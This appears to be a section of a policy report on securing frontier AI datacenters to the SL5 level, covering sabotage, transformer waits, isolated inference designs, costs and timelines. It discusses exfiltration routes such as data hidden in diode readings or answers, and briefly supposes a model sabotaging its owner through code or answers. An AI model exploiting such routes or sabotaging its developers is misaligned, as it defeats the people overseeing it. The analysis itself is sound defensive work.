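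Harris and Harris told *Time* magazine about an attack on an AI datacenter that would have stopped it for months had it succeeded, but they did not name the site or the component. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones struck three Amazon Web Services sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, which the American Security Project calls the first publicly confirmed military attack on AI-capable datacenters. In 2023, Iranian hackers took over an industrial controller at a water utility in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and forced its staff to run the system by hand. The Chinese group Volt Typhoon spent ten months inside a small electricity and water utility in Massachusetts. A datacenter that depends on such a utility can lose power or water without any breach of its own network.

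How long a stoppage lasts depends heavily on the wait for replacements. EEPower's *Transformer supply chain woes persist as energy demand grows* gives these averages from a survey in the second quarter of 2025 by the research company Wood Mackenzie:

| Equipment | Average wait |
|---|---|
| Distribution transformer (smaller units near the point of use) | 30 weeks |
| Power transformer (large units in substations) | 128 weeks |
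| Generator step-up transformer (connects a power plant to the grid) | 144 weeks |

The wait for large transformers was about 50 weeks in 2021, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*, and had not clearly improved by 2026. In May, pv magazine (2026) reported waits of up to four years for high-capacity units. In August, Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer*, still used the 128-week average and noted that a datacenter building takes only about two years to construct. New factories should start to shorten the wait around 2028.

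Buyers can shorten the wait a little by paying more. Hitachi Energy flew two transformers of more than 80 tonnes each from Poland to Chicago for a US datacenter, according to Rzeczpospolita. The security lead's estimate of six to twelve months is well below the average wait for a large transformer, but the estimate may have been for a different component, or the company may have expected to get ahead of other customers.

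### Spares, separate controls and on-site power

The most direct protection is to buy a spare transformer in advance, which can cut a wait of two years or more to the time needed to move and connect the spare, perhaps weeks. The operator should store it away from the unit it would replace, so that one attack cannot destroy both, and guard it as carefully, since a stored machine is easy to tamper with. Several medium-sized transformers are easier to back up than one very large unit, because a single spare can replace any of them.

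Engineers call a fully duplicated system 2N. The American Security Project applies the term to power, cooling and AI hardware together, but an operator worried about sabotage could duplicate only the power and cooling. Two identical systems can still share a hidden fault. For example, if both sets of pumps run the same tampered firmware, they may stop together, so the second set needs a different controller.

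A cooling failure leaves little time to react. A 100-megawatt hall that uses 2.4 cubic meters of water per second would need a tank of about 1,400 cubic meters of chilled water to get through a ten-minute chiller failure, provided the pumps keep running. Controls inside the building have to start the backup automatically, because help from outside would arrive too late.

Those controls should have their own network, separate from the office, the research systems and the servers' management network, so that an intruder who has taken over a server has no route to the pumps. Staff also need switches and valves they can work by hand. Even with separate networks, the servers can affect the power supply because they determine how much power the hall draws. According to the American Security Project, attackers who manipulate the workload could make a single site's demand jump or fall by more than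 100 megawatts, which could disturb the grid. Batteries can absorb part of the change, and hardware limits on how fast demand may rise would also help.

On-site power protects against an attack on the grid. Batteries carry the load until generators start, and the generators run for as long as they have fuel. A permanent gas plant can replace the grid altogether, but its pipeline is another target, and it may need step-up transformers, which take longer to get than other types. Harris and Harris found in 2025 that makers of gas turbines had sold out, so operators should order on-site generation with the site rather than wait until after an attack.

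### When availability and secrecy conflict

Suppliers of chillers, generators and batteries often maintain them remotely. Their engineers can see a bearing wearing out weeks before it fails and correct a setting without traveling to the site. An attacker who breaks into the supplier gets the same access, possibly to many datacenters at once. An air-gapped site has to give up remote maintenance. It can still send readings through a data diode, but the readings reveal when the site is busy, and planted software could hide a stolen key in them.

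The alternative is to keep specialists on site or bring them in for each repair. The escort rule for Red Zones slows these visits. Putting power and cooling equipment outside the Red Zone makes repairs faster but gives more people access to machines that can shut down the hall.

A second supplier can also improve availability but weaken secrecy. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 10 percent chance of compromising each of two suppliers, independently, and that either supplier's equipment can keep the site running alone. The attacker must compromise both to stop the site, so the probability of a shutdown falls from 10 percent to 1 percent (0.1 × 0.1). But if one tampered machine is enough to leak a secret, the attacker needs to compromise only one supplier, and the probability of a leak rises from 10 percent to 19 percent. Two suppliers therefore make sense for pumps and transformers,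 which never handle the weights. For a component that handles keys, one supplier that the operator has examined closely may be safer, unless the two products work in series, like the paired encryptors between sites.

A backup datacenter in another region raises the same problem on a larger scale. It can take over after a drone strike or a long power failure, but keeping a copy of the weights there gives thieves a second target that needs the same guards, chips and shielding. The operator could instead store no weights at the backup site and bring them on encrypted drives after an attack, but the interruption would be longer.

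## What would a datacenter designed for security from the start look like, and what could it not do?

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a datacenter that only runs finished models and leaves out whatever that job does not need. An operator could instead add the chips, shielding and guards that SL5 requires to a datacenter that otherwise resembles today's, with general-purpose servers that run almost any program. The SL5 Standard describes a site where people also train models and experiment on them, and this extra work accounts for most of the differences between its design and RAND's.

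### A site that only answers questions

RAND designed its secure inference datacenter (SIDC) to meet SL5. The model arrives fully trained, so its weights never need to leave. RAND divides the site into strictly separated parts, or realms, with data diodes and tightly specified protocols controlling what passes between them. The software is fixed, outside connections are limited, and few people may enter.

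Suppose a government analyst wants the model to compare two reports. In a site built from these parts, the request might travel like this:

1. The analyst's terminal sends the text to an intake realm, which holds no weights. A small program checks that the request has the one permitted format, such as plain text up to a fixed length, and rejects anything else.
2. A diode carries the request to the inference realm, so the intake machines do not even learn whether it arrived.
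3. Accelerators run the model with software that the operator approved in advance. The model cannot open a web page or run code that it has written.
4. Another diode carries the answer to a release realm, where a small program checks its format and length before passing it to the analyst.

The two diodes form a loop, so information still travels both ways. An attacker who controlled the inference software could hide stolen data in the answers, so the site would still need a cap on outbound data. But the loop removes the many small messages that ordinary network software exchanges to open and maintain a connection. Attackers often get in through flaws in the code that handles those messages. A diode path needs much simpler code, which engineers can examine far more thoroughly.

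### Proof in place of testing

RAND would use formal verification for the protocols between realms and for other components that need high assurance. Engineers write a specification, a mathematical statement of what a component must and must never do. They then prove that the component meets it for every possible input, and usually have a computer check each step of the proof.

Testing covers only the inputs that somebody tries. If the intake program accepts messages of 10,000 characters, and each character can take 100 values, there are 100^10,000 possible messages, which is too many to test, but a proof can cover them all. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) calls formal methods the "gold standard" for software of this kind.

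The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. In 2009 its developers proved that about 8,700 lines of its code matched their specification, after roughly 20 person-years of work. Boeing engineers later put seL4 on an unmanned helicopter for a US military research program. Professional attackers who were given full control of the software in one compartment could not break into the others. RAND's partitions need much the same ability to contain an attacker who controls one of them.

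At the seL4 rate of about 435 lines per person-year, verifying the 30 million or more lines of the Linux kernel would take about 69,000 person-years. The true figure would be higher, because the difficulty of a proof grows faster than the size of the program. Brookings' *Formal methods as a path toward better cybersecurity* describes this growth as exponential. The difficulty of verification helps explain why RAND wants minimal, purpose-built components. It is also a reason to keep the software fixed, since changing the code can invalidate the proof.

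AI may reduce the labor of formal verification. RAND is funding an attempt by the companies Galois and Math, Inc. to verify part of WireGuard, a widely used program for encrypted connections. According to Galois' *High Voltage*, they aim to verify about 1,200 lines of Linux kernel code that set up each connection. Galois writes of the approach, "We just need to prove that it works at scale." Formal verification therefore looks ready for small components such as the intake check, given specialists and time, but not for all the software that runs a large model.

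A proof also depends on its assumptions. The seL4 proof assumes that the processor works as documented, so it offers no protection against a chip altered in the factory. A proof also cannot rule out leaks through radio emissions or timing if its specification leaves them out.

### Removing features instead of guarding them

In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026), Steve Comer of RAND and consultant William Young describe how a team can arrive at a design like RAND's. They used System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety engineering method that starts with the losses an owner cannot accept and derives the constraints a design must meet. Security teams more often start with a list of threats and choose a control for each.

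They listed the steps a datacenter performs, cut every step and feature they could, and defined how each remaining controller must behave. They then repeated the process. The table shows their five main decisions and the likely drawbacks of each.

| Topic | Decision | Likely price |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Delay-tolerant, intermittent service | No guarantee of an immediate answer |
| Software and connections | Fixed software, no networking | Slow updates, no online tools |
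| Design approach | Custom, special-purpose | Less use of standard equipment; hard to convert to other work |
| Material flow | Restricted physical inputs | Slower delivery of spare parts |
| Human presence | Minimal staff on site | Slower repairs |

Comer and Young conclude that adding controls to a general-purpose system has "limited upside." Their slides do not give the full argument, but the likely reasoning is that a general-purpose server can run any program an attacker brings to it, so every control has to distinguish harmful uses from legitimate ones. The controls are also software, with flaws of their own. If the server cannot load new programs, the controls have much less to check. Comer and Young compare the resulting datacenter to a factory, which has a defined process and defined inputs.

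Their conclusion makes most sense for the highest security level. Three weeks after the SIDC design appeared, RAND published *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), which takes the approach that Comer and Young criticize. It proposes 262 controls, adapted from the NIST catalogue, to protect weights against organized criminals and insiders. RAND expects developers to introduce them step by step within six to 12 months. Added controls may well be enough against attackers who give up when a target becomes too expensive, but a state with a billion dollars can keep looking for a flaw that the controls don't cover.

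A designer could go further and build one model's weights permanently into the metal of a chip, so that the chip could run nothing else. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* considers such chips theoretically possible but unlikely to meet the industry's needs, because developers release new models often, their internal designs change, and demand varies. An SIDC is less rigid because an operator can replace the weights, but a model with a new internal design may still need new software, which would have to be reviewed and proved again.

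### Why research needs two networks

Researchers, and models doing research, write new programs all day. If those programs ran beside the weights, the developer would have to either review every one, which would nearly stop the work, or give unreviewed code a path to the weights. The SL5 Standard avoids this choice by keeping experiments on the outer network. The programs that use the weights directly run in the weight enclaves and change less often, so the developer has time to review them.

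The outer network needs strong protection of its own, because it carries the developer's research methods and the model's answers, which a rival could use to train a similar model.

| | RAND's inference site | SL5 Standard's research site |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Runs finished models | Training, experiments and internal use |
| Code beside the weights | Fixed | Signed, but updated as research advances |
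| Other code | As little as possible | Experiments without full human review |
| What comes in | Requests, and occasionally a new model | Training data, software and research code as well |
| People | Few on site | Researchers at several locations |
| Secrets | Weights, algorithms, requests and answers | The same, plus ongoing research |

An attacker has many more ways into the research site. A poisoned dataset, a recruited researcher or a flaw in an experiment's software could each give them a foothold on the outer network, even if the enclave stays secure. The model may also be more dangerous there, because it writes and runs code. In the SIDC sketched above, a model could sabotage its owner only through its answers.

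However, an SIDC protects a model only after training. If a thief copies the weights from the training site, protecting them later is of little use against theft. A government that wants to keep its most capable model from a rival state therefore needs the research site too, or at least a training site with similar protection. An owner can build the smaller SIDC first only if it accepts that risk or mainly wants to protect the requests and answers.

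### What users and researchers give up

A developer cannot sell access to a model over the internet from behind an air gap. It could put another copy in an ordinary datacenter for its customers, but a thief would attack that copy instead. SL5 therefore suits models that a developer keeps for internal use, and the developer could sell access to older models from an ordinary datacenter once it no longer minds losing them. RAND accepts that the design's constraints limit its general use and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

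Even these users may find it restrictive. War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude to help generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of a military campaign. A commander working at that speed, or an emergency dispatcher, could hardly use the intermittent service that Comer and Young chose. An analyst who can wait an hour for a report would have less trouble. RAND's design would need duplicate equipment or several sites to offer continuous service without giving up isolation.

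Updates are another difficulty. The same article reports that a Pentagon strategy from January 2026 requires the department to adopt leading models within 30 days of their release. An SIDC might meet that deadline if a new model ran on the existing software. If the model needed new code, engineers would have a month to write, check and install it.

Slow updates also reduce computing speed. NVIDIA credits part of the good performance of its confidential computing to recent changes in the open-source programs that run models. One change lets a server copy finished tokens from the accelerator while it continues with other work. A site with fixed software would not get such improvements until its next approved release. Security fixes would also arrive late, although isolation gives an attacker fewer chances to exploit a known flaw in the meantime.

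Researchers would most notice the ban on interactive coding on the machines that hold the weights. Suppose a training run becomes unstable and an engineer wants to know why. On an ordinary cluster she can inspect internal values, change a line of code and try again in ten minutes, or up to 48 times in an eight-hour day. If each new program takes four hours to review, test and sign, she gets two attempts a day. A developer can reduce these delays by approving a broad set of diagnostic tools in advance and by reproducing the problem with a smaller model on the outer network. Neither helps with an unanticipated fault that appears only in the full model. These times are illustrative, and measurements from a developer working under such rules would be more useful.

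Limiting staff access causes more trouble at the research site than at the inference site. If an inference site has 10,000 accelerators, 5 percent fail each year and technicians enter once a month, about 42 accelerators (0.4 percent) will be out of service just before each visit. The loss is larger if one bad chip takes a whole server out of use, but the other servers can keep answering requests. In a large training run, the accelerators work in step, so a single failure can stop all of them until the software removes the faulty machine or someone replaces it. The research site therefore needs more spare machines or more people with clearance to make repairs.

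### Training across several sites

A developer may want to train one model in several datacenters because no single site has enough power. In the usual method, each site works on different data and calculates gradients, which indicate how to change each weight. The sites combine their gradients after every step so their weights stay identical. For a model with one trillion parameters, at 2 bytes per gradient, each of two sites has to send the other about 2 TB per step.

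The SL5 Standard allows this transfer only on encrypted physical media, because it would exceed any useful cap on an enclave's outbound data. Suppose training takes 100,000 steps of one minute each, or about 69 days of computing. The table shows how much time the exchanges would add if the sites waited for each one.

| How the gradients travel | One exchange of 2 TB | 100,000 exchanges |
|---|---|---|
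| Ordinary link of 800 Gbit/s | 20 seconds | 23 days |
| Encrypted drives, delivered in 24 hours | 1 day | 274 years |
| Enclave link capped at 1 MB/s | 23 days | About 6,300 years |

On the fast link, the sites could hide much of the delay by sending some gradients while they calculate others. Compressing the gradients would shorten the transfer over either link, but it would barely help with the drives, since most of that delay comes from transporting them.

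The sites could exchange data less often. With one delivery a day, each site would send 69 batches during the run, or 138 TB instead of 200,000 TB. But each site would take 1,440 training steps between exchanges, and the two copies of the model would drift apart. In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers trained small language models well with about 500 steps between exchanges. That is encouraging, but this run would involve a trillion parameters and nearly three times as many steps between exchanges.

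Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, reinforcement learning in which sites exchange gradients daily. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, and the developer strengthens the behavior that scored well. Much of the computing goes into the attempts. A site can produce these with slightly outdated weights, so a day's delay may do less harm. The researchers warn that training across sites may still be infeasible under the rule.

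A developer that follows the standard should therefore plan to fit each large training run into one facility. That requires a lot of power in one place and makes the facility a more valuable target for sabotage. Delivering a finished model to an SIDC is much easier, because the developer has to transfer 2 TB only once.

### Could anyone build it today?

RAND says that SIDCs "can be implemented today using proven technologies." The claim is strongest for isolation. Companies sell data diodes, and builders know how to construct SCIFs. Governments already use guarded devices, often inside SCIFs, to pass information between networks with different secrecy levels. Small verified components such as seL4 have run in real systems for years.

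The accelerators are a harder case, although an inference site needs less from them than a research site does. NVIDIA encrypts the links among up to eight Blackwell GPUs. A server with eight of the largest has roughly 2 TB of memory, enough for a trillion-parameter model stored at 1 byte per parameter. An inference site could therefore run many separate servers and never send unencrypted weights between them, whereas a large training run has to connect thousands of accelerators. An inference site can also run a fixed program, which gives an attacker fewer ways to combine approved operations into a leak.

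But the chip's design remains closed, its protection still depends partly on the host's processor, and NVIDIA does not claim that it stops sophisticated physical attacks. RAND describes its method as running from "concept to circuit," and Comer and Young chose custom, special-purpose equipment. Following either approach literally would require new chips, which take years to develop. A site built today would have to use commercial accelerators and rely on its walls, small staff and diodes to make up for the chips' weaknesses.

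Proven parts also don't guarantee that the whole datacenter will be secure. In August 2026 RAND was still urging others to start detailed design and prototyping, which suggests that nobody had yet built and tested a complete SIDC. The SL5 Task Force is also at an early stage. *Guy*, a profile by the research program MATS of the engineer who leads the task force's datacenter project, says the task force is building prototypes of mock SL5 datacenters with leading AI developers. Faults may well appear where the parts meet, for example if the release program accepts an answer format that leaves room for hidden data. A pilot site with a worthless model would let a skilled team look for such faults before anyone trusted the design with real weights.

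## How much do these protections add to cost and construction time?

There appears to be no public, itemized estimate of an SL5 datacenter's cost. Nevo comes closest, writing that full-scale SL5 facilities would need "tens of billions in funding". An ordinary one-gigawatt (GW) AI datacenter already costs that much, so we can't tell from his figure how much would go to security. A more useful estimate starts with the price of an ordinary site and adds the extra construction, the lost computing and the lost time separately.

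### What an ordinary gigawatt costs

Epoch AI, a research institute, tracks large datacenters through satellite images and building permits. Its *Methodology* puts the cost of a datacenter at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, the power used by the computers and network equipment. Of this, $26 billion pays for servers and networking, and $12 billion for land, buildings, power and cooling. The cost per gigawatt of the site's total power is lower, typically $30 billion, because the total also includes power for cooling and other overheads.

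In June 2026, the investment research firm Bernstein put the cost much higher, at $47.3 billion per gigawatt of total power for a site filled with NVIDIA's Vera Rubin racks (卜淑情, 2026, *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*). The racks account for $32.3 billion and everything else for $15 billion. Memory prices probably explain part of the difference from Epoch's figure, since Bernstein expects the fast memory beside each GPU to more than triple in price by 2027. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* attributes nearly the same figure to the manufacturer Foxconn. The rack count and rack price in that article match Bernstein's, so the figure may not be an independent estimate.

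By October, Bernstein's range was $34.6 billion to $39.5 billion, depending on the accelerator, according to 东方财富网's *伯恩斯坦拆解AI基建成本* (2026). Vera Rubin was still the most expensive option, but its estimate was about $8 billion lower than in June. That change is larger than most of the security costs estimated below, so an operator could easily mistake a security premium for a change in memory prices. *Data centre construction cost trends*, by the construction consultancy Turner & Townsend, also notes that global benchmark data for AI datacenters is not yet extensive.

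### How far SCIF costs carry over

The percentage premium for building an office as a SCIF would be a poor guide to the premium for a datacenter. Walls, doors and ceilings make up much of the cost of an office, but a datacenter's construction budget goes largely to electrical and cooling machinery, which steel mesh and thicker plasterboard do not make more expensive. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, an article about an earlier Bernstein analysis, puts generators and turbines at 6 percent of a site's total cost, transformers at 5 percent, and battery-backed power supplies and cooling at 4 percent each.

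Bernstein counts 3,557 racks in a gigawatt datacenter, at about $9.1 million each. If shielding, filters and special pipework added $100,000 per rack, the total would be about $356 million. These protections would have to add more than $1 million per rack to raise Bernstein's $15 billion construction cost by 25 percent, so a 25 percent premium is probably a generous allowance for walls and shielding.

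It would not cover complete protection against sabotage. On Epoch's $38 billion site, a second set of all the power and cooling equipment listed above would cost about $7.2 billion, or 60 percent of the construction budget. Ordinary sites already have some backup equipment, so the added cost could be smaller. A spare for every tenth transformer would cost about $190 million. The choice between spares and full duplication may affect the construction premium more than the choice of walls.

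Guards and escorts cost little compared with the datacenter itself. Bernstein assumes that even the largest datacenters need only eight to ten employees, while the SL5 Standard's two-person rule requires about nine for each separately staffed zone. If a site hired 300 extra guards, escorts and technicians at $200,000 a year each, they would add $60 million a year. That is less than 1 percent of the $8.5 billion that Epoch AI estimates it costs each year to own and run a datacenter with a gigawatt of IT power.

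### Amazon's classified clouds

Governments already pay for air-gapped datacenters. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, opened one for Top Secret work in 2014 and another for Secret work in 2017, according to Maruccia in *Amazon is building a massive $50 billion AI cloud*. It added a second region (a separate group of datacenters) for each classification between 2018 and 2025. AWS plans to spend up to $50 billion on nearly 1.3 GW of new computing capacity for the US government, with construction expected to start in 2026.

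That is about $38 billion per gigawatt, which almost exactly matches Epoch's estimate for an ordinary site if AWS means IT power and is 28 percent above it if AWS means total power. The plan also includes an unclassified region and Amazon's own Trainium chips, whose cost may differ from NVIDIA's. The announcement is therefore consistent with almost any ordinary construction premium, but it suggests that isolation is unlikely to double the cost of a whole site.

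Another AWS plan suggests how large classified AI systems may become. ExecutiveBiz's *AWS, NVIDIA to Deploy 2M GPUs, Build Federal AI Factories* reports that the two companies will put 100,000 GPUs on infrastructure for Impact Level 6 and above. Impact Level 6 is the US Defense Department's security level for Secret data, and Thiergart and colleagues plan to base their complete standard on it. If all 100,000 GPUs were Rubin models, their racks would draw about 300 megawatts.

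Such sites are good precedents for air gaps, secure buildings and cleared staff, but weaker evidence about the total cost of SL5, because SL5 also requires tamper-resistant accelerators and a hardware cap on outbound data.

The government's experience also suggests that construction budgets leave out the expense of moving existing work onto the new systems. Many intelligence workloads had not moved to AWS even after it built the classified regions, according to Infobae's *AWS invertirá USD 1.000 millones para llevar inteligencia artificial a la seguridad* (2026). Konkel's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads* (2026) reports that AWS is offering agencies up to $1 billion in credits, and Infobae says the credits are for workloads that move. An AI developer would also have to move its software and data onto the SL5 Network and adapt its working habits, which it might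 find harder than building the facility.

### Adding up the cost of a new site

The extra cost of a secure site has three main parts: more expensive construction, lost computing capacity and delay. A simple formula combines them:

extra cost = p × B + [f / (1 − f)] × (B + C) + a × C × m / 12

Here B is the ordinary cost of construction, including power and cooling, and C is the cost of the computing equipment. The construction premium is p, and f is the fraction of computing capacity lost to security. The number of months the equipment stands idle is m, and a is the yearly cost of owning it, as a fraction of its price.

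The middle term assumes that the operator buys enough extra capacity to make up for the loss. At a 5 percent loss, each machine does 95 percent of its normal work, so the site needs about 1.053 times as many machines (1/0.95). The extra machines also need power, cooling and space, which is why the term includes B.

A hypothetical $50 billion site might include $35 billion of computing equipment that lasts four years. A 25 percent premium on the other $15 billion adds $3.75 billion. Replacing a 5 percent loss of capacity costs about $2.6 billion. Leaving the equipment idle for three months wastes one-sixteenth of its life, or about $2.2 billion.

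The table repeats the calculation with the two published cost estimates, using a = 24 percent for both. Epoch uses this value to spread the price of servers, including the cost of capital, over their life. It is close to the 25 percent a year implied by a four-year life.

| Billions of dollars | Round numbers | Epoch | Bernstein, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 15 | 12 | 15 |
| Computing equipment | 35 | 26 | 32.3 |
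| 25% construction premium | 3.75 | 3.0 | 3.75 |
| 5% capacity loss | 2.6 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Three idle months | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Total extra cost | 8.6 | 6.6 | 8.2 |
| Share of ordinary cost | 17% | 17% | 17% |

The share hardly changes because computing equipment makes up about 70 percent of the cost in all three estimates. If the three security assumptions are right, a developer can therefore use 17 percent as a rough figure even though the price of a gigawatt is disputed.

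These assumptions are much less certain than the prices. The 5 percent loss is slightly above the average slowdown that NVIDIA measured for confidential computing during inference. The 25 percent premium and the three months are illustrative. For comparison, Epoch's cost model uses a construction premium of 7 to 10 percent for liquid cooling, which also affects every rack.

The formula leaves out some costs, such as any premium that suppliers charge for accelerators with the required security features. A 5 percent premium would add about $700 million to the cost of a gigawatt of Rubin GPUs. The formula also assumes that the operator can get more power. Making up for a 5 percent loss takes about 53 extra megawatts at a one-gigawatt site. If the grid connection cannot supply that power, the operator has to do less computing, whatever its budget.

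### Which assumption matters most?

The next table varies one input at a time for Epoch's $38 billion site. The ranges are meant to cover plausible cases, but the values within them are not necessarily equally likely.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction premium | 10%: $1.2 billion | 25%: $3.0 billion | 50%: $6.0 billion |
| Lost capacity | 2%: $0.8 billion | 5%: $2.0 billion | 20%: $9.5 billion |
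| Idle equipment | None: $0 | 3 months: $1.6 billion | 12 months: $6.2 billion |

Security adds about 5 percent to the cost of the site when all three inputs are at their low values and 57 percent when all three are at their high values.

A month of delay costs about $520 million, the same as raising the construction premium by 4.3 percentage points. Each percentage point of lost computing capacity costs about $400 million. An operator should therefore be willing to spend more on the building to avoid a delay or keep the computers running at full speed. For example, paying an extra 10 percent for construction would be worthwhile if it saved three months.

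For a site that only runs finished models, the capacity loss is probably small, so delay is likely to determine the result. It would take nearly ten months of delay to outweigh the other two costs at their middle values. For a research site, lost capacity could matter more. If slow code reviews and access restrictions left the machines without useful work a fifth of the time, the developer would need 25 percent more capacity to do the same amount of research, even though the accelerators might still run at nearly full speed.

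Nobody has published a measurement of this loss of productivity under SL5 rules. RAND's interviewees strongly disagreed about limits on outbound data. Some thought developers could introduce them without much harm to legitimate work, while others expected severe harm. Thiergart said that the extreme compartmentalization typical of US government programs would reduce AI developers' productivity too much to be practical. Trying the standard's working rules on an ordinary research cluster would probably improve the cost estimate more than getting a detailed quote for walls.

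Delays also cost more when equipment has a shorter useful life. Epoch estimates that a gigawatt site costs about $13 billion a year if its IT equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. Ignoring the cost of capital, leaving $26 billion of equipment idle for three months wastes $2.2 billion if the equipment lasts three years and $1.1 billion if it lasts six. The shorter life may be more realistic for a leading developer, whose machines lose much of their value when a better generation arrives. Bernstein rates a Vera Rubin rack at 3.5 times the computing speed of a Blackwell rack at 8-bit precision.

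### When security work costs no time

The length of a project depends on its critical path, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. An extra month of work on that chain delays the opening by a month, but extra work elsewhere may cause no delay.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) found that the large sites it tracked take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt. The one-year figure was xAI's projection for Colossus 2. The average wait for a large power transformer is about 30 months, while a building takes two years, so an operator that orders a transformer when construction starts may have a finished building without power for about six months.

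Security work on the building can use those six months. If the power is ready after P months and an ordinary building after b months, and security adds s months to the building work, then

delay = max(P, b + s) − max(P, b)

The table gives the cost of idle computing equipment on Epoch's site, assuming that the equipment arrives in time for the original opening date.

| Power ready | Ordinary building ready | Security adds | Delay | Idle equipment |
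|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 months | 24 months | 4 months | None | $0 |
| 30 months | 24 months | 9 months | 3 months | $1.6 billion |
| 12 months | 12 months | 4 months | 4 months | $2.1 billion |
| 12 months | 12 months | 9 months | 9 months | $4.7 billion |

Shielding work can be done without delaying a site that is still waiting for a grid connection, but at a site with its own generators, the same work can cause a delay that costs billions. The developers that build fastest stand to lose the most from such delays, and they include some of the companies most likely to hold models worth protecting.

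An operator can reduce the loss by postponing delivery of the computers until the building is nearly ready. By Epoch's figures, leaving an empty building idle costs about $130 million a month, a quarter as much as leaving the computing equipment idle. But a developer that postpones delivery may lose its place in a supplier's queue, and it still has to wait for its new model.

### What could hold up the opening

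Permits come early, so designers can often plan the security features during the wait, which may be long. Uko (2026) reports in *Amazon warns $68 billion in blocked data centers threatens US AI lead* that the head of AWS objected to 100 proposed bans on datacenters. Amazon has an interest in easier permits, but local opposition could delay an SL5 site as well as an ordinary one. Security features might also require additional permits. According to Epoch, diesel generators and gas turbines usually require air-quality permits, so an operator that adds on-site power should include it in the first application.

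Permit files also create a security problem. Epoch finds blueprints, building counts and generator capacities in public applications and uses them to study sites. An operator that wants to hide its layout from a foreign intelligence service would need the local authority to withhold some of this information, and should settle this with the authority before submitting its plans.

A shortage of vetted builders could delay construction. Thiergart considers the US clearance process too slow for the AI industry, and an operator that starts vetting electricians after the walls are up will have to wait for them. The operator could instead start vetting during the permit stage and reserve the vetted crews for the Red Zones. This doesn't help if the region has too few suitable workers, which may happen when several large sites are being built at once.

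A factory can make the **shielding** enclosures while builders put up the hall, but engineers have to test them after installation. If each of 3,557 racks takes one team half a day, 20 teams working every day need about three months. Testing all the racks at the end would waste $1.6 billion of computing time on Epoch's site. Large datacenters usually open in stages, so the operator can test one hall while builders finish the next, and only the last hall's tests affect the final opening date.

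Accreditation works similarly. The government can approve a SCIF's plans during a wait for power, but the final inspection comes at the end. Self-certification under the SL5 Standard would at least avoid a government queue. Agencies can speed up official processes when they make it a priority. Infobae reports that the CIA cut its procurement times from 12–24 months to less than six, though this is only indirect evidence about how quickly the government could accredit a building, because the figure is for buying technology.

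Chip design follows a separate schedule from the building. If no supplier has planned the required circuits, the developer has to wait for a later generation of accelerators. It could open the site with weaker chips and replace them later, but the site would not meet SL5 until then. Leaving the building empty would instead cost about $1.6 billion a year on Epoch's figures. Chip design will therefore probably take longest for an operator that wants the full SL5 Standard. If the operator accepts commercial accelerators, power or the building will more often take longest.

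### How many years until SL5 is possible?

Published estimates range from a general warning about "years" to a target date, but they do not all describe the same achievement.

| Source | Time needed | What would be ready |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Some measures "may require years" | The full SL5 list for protecting weights |
| Thiergart, May 2025 | Up to three years, ideally less | The option for US developers to use SL5 |
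| Nevo | Two to three years | Tools for SL5, through a program led by the US government |
| Thiergart and colleagues, March 2026 | By 2028 or 2029, then up to six months | The option, followed by its activation |

RAND left out measures that depended on new research, so it expected the delay to come from developing and installing products. It advised developers that need several security levels within a few years to start the slow SL5 measures while still completing the lower levels.

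The other estimates are goals for a program of work, and they assume that governments and companies cooperate. Thiergart's target was based partly on a forecast that human-level AI might be less than two years away. She said the work should ideally take one to two years, but that the field was probably about three years late. The 2026 standard also cites OpenAI's expectation of automated AI researchers by 2028. These forecasts are a reason to want SL5 by then, but they don't show that builders and chipmakers can deliver it.

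Having the "option" of SL5 also requires less than a working SL5 site. The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. That is only possible if the building, the shielding and suitable accelerators are already in place, leaving mainly software, procedures and staffing to change. The six months cover only the final stage of a project that takes years, so a developer that starts with an ordinary site is unlikely to meet that target.

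Nevo wants the government to start with small pilot sites that run finished models, and to build full-scale facilities only after those pilots succeed. His timeline of two to three years therefore seems more plausible for the tools and pilots than for a completed gigawatt site. RAND is more optimistic about secure inference datacenters, but this doesn't contradict the slower estimates, which also cover training and research.

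Equipment wait times provide a rough check on the Task Force's dates. At the average transformer wait of 128 weeks, an operator had to order transformers by July 2026 to have a new site ready at the end of 2028, and by July 2027 for the end of 2029. An operator that already has transformers on order, or can generate its own power, could start building later, but it would still need accelerators whose makers had settled the security features years before.

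## Which protections can be added to a datacenter that already exists?

Developers opened or finished designing many of today's large sites before a standard for SL5 existed. The owners can't now order different chips or choose a larger plot of land, so they need to know how much they can still add. Edouard Harris, one of the two brothers behind the Gladstone AI investigation, was pessimistic about this in April 2025. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* quotes his warning that there could soon be "dozens of datacenter sites that are essentially stranded assets", meaning investments that lose their value long before their owners expected.

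### The case against retrofitting

The argument against relying on retrofits is mostly about time. By the time a site opens, the chipmaker has fixed the circuits and the builders have closed the walls, and a new transformer may take years to arrive. Harris and Harris, who conclude that security "can't be bolted on later," add a political difficulty. Few people will pay for protection against states while the military value of AI is still in doubt, and once that value is obvious, too little time will remain to build the protection.

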